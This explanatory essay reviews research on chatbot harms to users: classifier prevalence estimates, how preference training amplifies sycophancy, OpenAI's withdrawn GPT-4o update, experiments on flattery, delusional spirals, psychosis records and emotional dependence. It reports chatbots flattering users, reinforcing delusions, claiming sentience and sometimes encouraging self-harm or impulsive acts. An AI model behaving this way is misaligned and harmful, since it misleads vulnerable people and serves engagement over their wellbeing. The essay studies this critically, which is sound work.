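Suppose a condition is present in 1 in 10,000 conversations. A classifier has 99% sensitivity, meaning it flags 99% of the conversations with the condition, and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of those without it unflagged. In a million conversations, 100 have the condition and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 conversations. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about 1 in 100. Counting every flag as a real case would therefore overestimate the condition's prevalence about a hundredfold.

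This is called the base-rate problem, and OpenAI acknowledges it in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. That is a sensible choice for a safety feature. Anthropic, for example, runs a classifier on live conversations to find users who may need help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and showing someone an unnecessary helpline number does little harm. An estimate of prevalence, however, is accurate only if the false alarms happen to balance the missed cases or if someone measures both and corrects for them.

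Anthropic's classifiers found severe reality distortion in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, so their specificity for it must be much higher than 99%. Many of the cases could still be mistakes. Opus rated about 1,140 of 110,233 conversations as severe. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations, about half of the 1,140 would be errors, and the projected 76,000 a day would be closer to 38,000. A check on 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, cannot rule out that error rate.

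Opus might also have confused neighbouring levels. Moderate cases of reality distortion were about five times as common as severe ones, so if Opus had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those misrated cases would make up more than half of the severe total. The known error in the other direction is smaller. If Haiku discarded 12% of the severe cases, correcting for that would raise the rate only from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 1,150.

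Classifier errors can also inflate the count of users more than the count of messages. Suppose that OpenAI counts a user after a single flagged message, and that its classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000 for psychosis or mania. The average user sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025, so the classifier would wrongly flag about 0.026% of users each week, more than a third of the reported 0.07%. Only a tenth of the flagged messages would be mistakes, however, because false alarms are spread over many people, while someone in a manic episode may send dozens of relevant messages. OpenAI has not published the error rates that would show whether anything like this happened.

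Anthropic's analysis tool also groups similar conversations and writes a description of each group. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that these descriptions tend to overstate problems, so simple agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, as Sharma and colleagues did for their main rates. The warning applies more to their accounts of what happened in the conversations, including how often Claude's agreement was the cause.

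### Distress, bad answers and harm

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she plans to kill herself, and it responds kindly and persuades her to call a helpline. She counts toward OpenAI's 0.15%, even though the model behaved well and may have helped her. Now suppose a chatbot tells a cheerful man that he has overturned modern physics. The answer is bad, but he is not in distress, and if he soon forgets it, it has done him little harm.

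OpenAI's 0.07% and 0.15% figures describe the state of its users. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, so these figures do not show whether ChatGPT made anybody worse. The 65% to 80% reductions are in bad answers. In Anthropic's study, the rate of severe vulnerability describes users, and the rate of reality distortion potential mostly measures bad answers. The signs that people acted on Claude's advice come closest to measuring harm, but Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot directly confirm harm" from these conversations.

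Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives newer figures for everyday bad answers. It drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user. In about 38,000 of the remaining conversations, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, for instance for agreeing that a partner was at fault after hearing only one side. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, and relationship conversations made up about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

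The 9% is much higher than 1 in 1,300 partly because it includes milder behaviour and partly because it covers only conversations in which people asked for advice. As a share of all conversations, it is roughly 1 in 200. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations containing the kinds of pressure that had made Claude give in. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations where an earlier Claude had already begun to flatter the user. The test was deliberately hard, so it does not measure the rate in normal use, and Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

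Studies of people who have had serious problems produce far higher numbers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages to its participants attributed grand significance to the user. One told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Because of how the participants were chosen, this figure, like the 185 accounts from people who reported harm from chatbots, can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users receive such messages.

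Clinical records offer better evidence that someone is ill. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study at one large medical centre where 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. The chatbot may have helped cause some of those episodes, or people who were already becoming ill may have turned to it. The percentage covers only patients who reached a hospital, so it doesn't measure what share of chatbot users become psychotic.

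### What the transcripts leave out

Neither company compared its users with similar people who had no chatbot, or followed them to see what happened next. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, such as from friends, professionals or websites. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked otherwise. An experiment that randomly assigned people to different chatbots could show whether Claude changes people's minds.

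The transcripts also provide little evidence about gradual effects. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so if a woman asked Claude about her marriage every week for a year, their method would treat her conversations as unrelated and might rate every one as mild. It could miss persuasion drift for the same reason. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time is also poorly suited to finding subtle bias, which can be detected only by comparing many replies.

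These figures also don't show whether Claude or ChatGPT is safer. OpenAI mainly counted users while Anthropic counted conversations, and the companies looked for different things with different classifiers. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to vary substantially between companies, because the models behave differently and attract different people. They have published their classification prompts so that other companies can take the same measurements.

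Independent researchers have only limited means of checking the companies' work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The groups were free to publish unflattering results, but they saw only summaries and totals, not the conversations themselves, which makes misclassified conversations hard to catch. They studied how people work with Claude, how people feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. None set out to estimate how often Claude harms its users.

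## Why do chatbots flatter their users, and what does it do to them?

Chatbots flatter people partly because raters and users slightly prefer the more agreeable of two replies, and training can turn that preference into a habit. In experiments, flattery makes people surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace. But a chatbot that flatters can still improve people's decisions if it also mentions things they had not considered. The most serious suspected harm is delusion. There is good reason to think chatbots sometimes make delusions worse, but nobody knows how often.

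### How a slight preference becomes a habit

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave an early account of the mechanism. It used a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. The researchers described the replies by 23 features and predicted the choices from those features with 71% accuracy, about the same as a large preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

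Later work suggests that people's preference for agreeable replies is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader rate how strongly replies agreed with users in three datasets of human choices. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. They also point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear an objection.

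Much of the preference for agreeable replies appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when a user stated a correct fact. But when Chatbot Arena users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, they favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. A developer's choice of judges may therefore matter a good deal.

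Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right about the data, but training can still turn a weak preference into a strong one. Developers usually convert people's choices into scores, where the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. In the Anthropic dataset, when the two replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which gives a score difference of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. In the formula from the amateur-poem example, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.35/β), so a smaller β lets the model move further. If a model starts out giving the agreeable reply 50% of the time, it ends at 59% with β at 1, matching the raters, and at 97% with β at 0.1. Real models don't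 move that far, because many other qualities affect the score, but a model trained hard to give the kind of reply raters usually prefer will give it much more often than the raters chose it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process in general terms (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). As a remedy, it proposes considering only models that are no more sycophantic than the one before training, and picking the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

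Removing flattering examples from training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined preference data with no blatant flattery. In pairs where exactly one reply endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Models trained on this data still became more sycophantic, and the researchers think the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

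Chatbots can learn to flatter from AI judges as well as from human choices. Developers give these judges written criteria for a good reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small model with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and another with criteria that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the first agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

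The largest measured effect came from placing a profile of the user directly before the question, not from training. With the profile there, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised the rate, even when the personality was someone else's, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. A company could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic just by letting it remember its users.

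### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of training that made a chatbot flatter its users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published within a week of the withdrawal.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

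An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.1 higher than a gushing one on the primary signal, and the gushing reply scores 0.2 higher on clicks. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and clicks have the rest, the honest reply scores 0.07 higher overall. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the gushing reply scores 0.02 higher overall. Training then pushes the model towards gushing, even though the scores on each signal haven't changed.

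OpenAI then put the new model through its usual checks. It did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's written principles discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

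The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model had been ChatGPT's default for about four days. OpenAI's account does not include an estimate of how many of the chatbot's 500 million weekly users took its advice.

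OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider letting volunteers try models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had already said that it would let users choose between several default personalities. It admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although many people had come to use ChatGPT for it.

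The episode is good evidence that a company can make a chatbot more sycophantic without meaning to, and that its users' approval can hide the problem. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The clicks may have contributed less than people usually assume.

### What a flattering conversation does to people

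Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots flatter their users and how the flattery affects them. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 posts, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault.

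On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean percentage points, since the charts give differences from the human rate. They sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. These rates leave out replies that didn't clearly approve or disapprove. For the harmful acts, the typical model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of the full set.

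The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version, with 95% confidence intervals.

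| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. Even there, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A warm tone made no difference to either rating, so a company probably couldn't fix the problem by making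 its chatbot sound colder. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not make it less persuasive.

People also preferred the sycophantic version. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that this leaves companies with little commercial reason to fix the problem.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The results therefore compare a chatbot that approves with one that disapproves, and some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more conciliatory than they would have been alone. No one independently judged the conflicts in the live chat, so some people who came away believing they were in the right may have been correct. Participants also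 reported their intentions immediately after the conversation, and those intentions may not last.

### When the alternative is no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the condition that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and shares, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their final choice.

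The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were only 0.81 SD apart after talking to it, compared with 1.03 SD without a chatbot. If they had taken what it said at face value, they should have ended up further apart. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. People's answers also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

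The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect on the gap. 77% of the considerations it gave supported the user. The extra flattery cancelled nearly all of the benefit, but it didn't make people's choices more extreme than with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something useful from a chatbot and roughly discount its usual level of flattery, but fail to discount any flattery beyond that.

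The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that making a chatbot more sycophantic moves people towards what they already thought. They differ on whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no chatbot, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested. The benefits they found may not extend to personal conflicts, because few people feel as strongly about a hypothetical tax bill as about a row with their sister. A chatbot can also give someone new facts about tax, whereas its information about the row is usually limited to what the user has chosen to share.

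The studies also disagree about what users want. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though the evidence for this difference was weak. The simplest explanation is that people like approval up to a point. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot that was already fairly flattering with a very flattering one, and found that the extra flattery didn't make it more appealing. If this explanation is right, market pressure may keep chatbots at about their present level of sycophancy.

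### How a chatbot could mislead a careful thinker

In a delusional spiral, a person becomes dangerously confident of something outlandish over a series of conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether such a spiral could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly.

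In their example, a woman initially thinks there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each day brings two news items about them, and each item independently has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, those chances would be reversed. Every day she tells the chatbot whether she is worried, and the chance that she says she is equals the probability she currently gives to vaccines being dangerous. The chatbot then tells her about one of the two items.

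An alarming item is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so by Bayes' rule (the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence) each one multiplies the odds she gives to vaccines being dangerous by 1.5. Each reassuring item divides those odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous (odds of 99 to 1) once she has heard 12 more alarming items than reassuring ones.

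That rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, because it picks one of the two items at random and only 40% of what she hears is alarming. A sycophantic chatbot picks the item that best supports what she has just said. On days when she says she is worried, it can give her an alarming item without lying unless both items are reassuring, so she hears an alarming one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). On days when she says she is not worried, she hears an alarming item only if both are alarming, which is 16% of the time.

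As she worries more, she says so more often and hears alarming news more often. With a chatbot that always behaves this way, the tipping point is a belief of about 71%. Above that, more than half of what she hears is alarming, and her worry tends to grow by itself. She passes that point once she has heard three more alarming items than reassuring ones. The chatbot isn't trying to frighten her, and if she had happened to start with a few reassuring items, it would probably have helped her reach the truth sooner.

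A chatbot that invents news is worse. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. As the share of sycophantic replies rose from 0% to 100%, the share of simulated users who became 99% sure of a falsehood rose from almost 0% to 50%. A chatbot that invented items at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer simulated users.

So far the woman has reasoned perfectly, except that she wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. The researchers also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how sycophantic it is as they talk. This user was much harder to mislead, and a very sycophantic chatbot misled her less often than a moderately sycophantic one because she could spot it quickly. But a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one. A chatbot that selected true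 facts was more dangerous to her than one that made facts up, because selection is harder to detect.

These failures must be rare, though. If a reasoner starts out 50% sure of a claim and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave, then by probability theory she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The paper's title is therefore a little more alarming than its result for informed users, although Chandra and colleagues point out that even a slight increase in such failures can be dangerous at scale.

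The model shows that truthful flattery alone could mislead a reasonable person. It can't show how often this happens, because its user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, and not from friends, newspapers or a doctor. But real people are less careful than she is, and some are already ill.

### Evidence from people who came to harm

The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues, is the closest look at such conversations. They obtained chat logs from 19 people, many of them from the Human Line Project's support group, and used an AI model to label 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. On a test sample, the model's labels matched the majority view of human reviewers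 78% of the time.

The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages. All 19 people treated it as sentient, and about half of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. Users and chatbots seemed to encourage each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same in its next few messages. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic.

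The researchers checked by hand the 69 messages in which users mentioned suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. There were also 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged the violence, a third and a sixth of these cases.

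These logs can't show how common such spirals are, because of how the researchers chose the participants. They also can't show which of the chatbots' habits caused the harm, because the study had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but they counted summarising what the user had just said as one such sign. Good therapists do that too, and chatbots may do it just as often with people who come to no harm.

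Medical records avoid some, but not all, of this selection. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made matters worse for 38 of them, or about 1 in 1,400, mostly through delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the search found only the cases that someone happened to record.

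*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the American study cited earlier for finding that most such patients were in their first episode, reports a lower prevalence, 0.013% of patients with a recorded psychosis diagnosis, or about 1 in 7,700. The researchers suggest that this agrees with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But the hospital's figure is a share of patients who were already ill, while OpenAI's are shares of all users and all messages, so the similarity means very little. The researchers also found many cases after the release of GPT-4o. A flattering model doing harm could explain this, but so could more people using chatbots and more doctors asking about them.

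Researchers don't yet know whether chatbots cause psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the existing reports cannot establish causation. Individual cases often have several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, for instance, doctors concluded that the chatbot had reinforced the patient's beliefs but was not the main cause of the illness.

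Even a large effect could be hard to see. If 25 in every 100,000 people had a first episode of psychosis each year regardless of chatbots, that would be 300,000 people among 1.2 billion users, and many of them would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand. If chatbots raised the rate by 5%, they would cause 15,000 extra cases a year, but a hospital that normally sees 100 new patients would see 105, which nobody would notice. To detect the increase, researchers would need to follow a very large number of people or compare users of different models.

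### Are chatbots becoming less sycophantic?

The evidence on newer models depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran older sycophancy tests, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, on recent small and mid-sized models. The sycophancy rate was zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. The researchers took this as a sign that the tests had become too easy.

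Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Models seem to have largely stopped endorsing simple factual errors, but they still tend to take the user's side when there is no clear right answer.

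Anthropic reports that sycophancy has fallen from one generation of Claude to the next. This is compatible with a flat trend across the industry, since Anthropic is only one of the 17 companies and its recent figures come from a deliberately hard test. There are also signs of progress with the most vulnerable users. The American hospital study cites simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

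Many users notice the flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users from the second half of 2025. Many people found the praise irritating rather than harmful, because it wasted their time and made the chatbot less credible. Some tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it would object, or by asking another chatbot the same question. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, valued the affirmation and sought it out. A companion paper, *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), estimates that about 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusions.

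These are shares of forum posts that the researchers found by searching for words such as "flattery", so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. They also leave out the users who matter most here, those who believe the praise and so have no reason to complain. Users who notice that a chatbot praises everything can discount the praise, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair".

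We don't know whether the effects last, since both sets of experiments measured people immediately after they had used the chatbot. Regular use might make people more susceptible or teach them to be sceptical. The only hint comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the chatbot than less frequent users did. That suggests experience helps, though people who are already good at judging a chatbot's advice may use chatbots more.

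## Do chatbots make people emotionally dependent?

Experiments show that a warmer chatbot makes people somewhat more attached to it. It is much less clear whether chatbots also make people lonelier or damage their relationships. Heavy users tend to be worse off than light ones, but lonely people seek out chatbots, and no study has convincingly shown how much of the difference chatbots cause. The clearest distress has been among users after a company changed or withdrew the model they were used to.

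### How dependence could form

Suppose a man moves to a new city after a divorce. Calling an old friend takes some effort, and the friend may be busy, but a chatbot answers at any hour and is nearly always kind. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on researchers who think chatbots encourage addictive use by instantly granting almost any request. Harvard's D3 research institute adds that talking to a chatbot carries little risk of rejection. If the man chooses the chatbot most evenings, the friendship may weaken, which makes the chatbot more attractive.

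Memory and confiding could strengthen the habit of talking to a chatbot. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce spares him from explaining it again, which gives him a reason not to stop or switch. He may also tell it things he has told nobody else. Friends usually confide in each other, but the chatbot has no troubles of its own and never needs his help. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that talking to chatbots may bring fewer benefits than human relationships because it lacks this reciprocity.

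Some companies also have a commercial reason to encourage the habit. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, write that developers explicitly optimise many conversational systems for engagement and longer interactions. A developer with those goals would count the man's evenings alone with the chatbot as a success.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

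*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style and subject of conversations affect how people feel. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

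The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported some small effects of the conditions, such as slightly less loneliness among people who used a voice, but the revised version no longer reports them.

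The researchers randomised the kind of conversation but let participants choose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavier use and harm does not show that the chatbot caused the harm. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that cannot account for what happened during the month. If a woman's partner leaves her in the second week, she may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot has no effect on her loneliness. The starting score for dependence has a further weakness, because the researchers measured it after people had used the chatbot for a week.

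The lack of an effect from the conditions is not very reassuring either. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, compared with 17 minutes for ordinary users of the app by November 2025. About 330 people used each form of the chatbot, so the study could have missed an effect of around 0.1 SD, which would still matter across a billion users. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

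In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional content, and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but few people in either group did.

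The classifiers covered only English conversations in voice mode, which are probably more emotional than typical ones. In a preliminary check, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But these signs are probably concentrated among a few people in other kinds of conversation too. If dependence is concentrated in the same way, even a large study of average users will include very few of the people most at risk.

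### What a warmer model does

The best evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the open model Llama-3.1-70B, they found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warm ones joked, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

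People who talked to the warm versions felt more understood than those who talked to the cold ones, by about 10 points out of 100. They were also 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and relied on the model slightly more. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, the model's warmth must have caused these differences.

The warm versions became less appealing over time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in every group, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to a habit in which people want something more while enjoying it less. However, much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so some of it may be ordinary regret at the ending.

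These results also suggest how training could unintentionally produce attachment. A reward signal based on people's first impressions would favour a warm model, because those impressions overstate how much people will like it a month later. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions and lower with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were warmer, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. On the scale used in the experiment, where 0 is the unmodified Llama model and 1 is the warmest version, the typical model from 2025 scored 0.28.

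People's reliance on the model depended more on the subject of conversation than on the model's warmth. People assigned to discuss emotional topics relied on the model 8.6 points more than those assigned politics, and the gap grew over the month. Someone who takes her problems to a chatbot every day may come to rely on it even if it is cold. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations didn't change how much people liked it, which is some evidence against memory as a cause of dependence, at least over four weeks.

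The month of conversations did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. But the experiment does not show that warm models cause the kind of emotional dependence that matters most, where relationships, wellbeing or duties suffer. Someone can be a little sad to lose a pleasant daily conversation without having neglected anybody.

### Companion users and young people

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford, has had more attention than the experiments. It found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, and that the link was stronger among those who told the chatbot more about themselves. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work on 4 August 2026, and describes the finding as a reversal of the normal rule that confiding in others does people good.

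That goes further than the preprint's results. After accounting for companionship use, one of its three analyses linked confiding with slightly higher wellbeing, and the other two found no significant link. The negative pattern appeared when companionship use was combined with confiding. Zhang and her colleagues also point out that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to confide in it.

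Following the same people over time can help establish whether heavy chatbot use or low wellbeing came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing at the end. But people who began as intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were intensive users at the end spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

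The effect along this path was small. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start had wellbeing about 0.03 SD lower a year later. The order of events is uncertain because the researchers measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who stopped seeing friends because of depression would fit the pattern just as well as someone who replaced friends with a chatbot. 63% of the original participants did not return, so the results may not represent all users.

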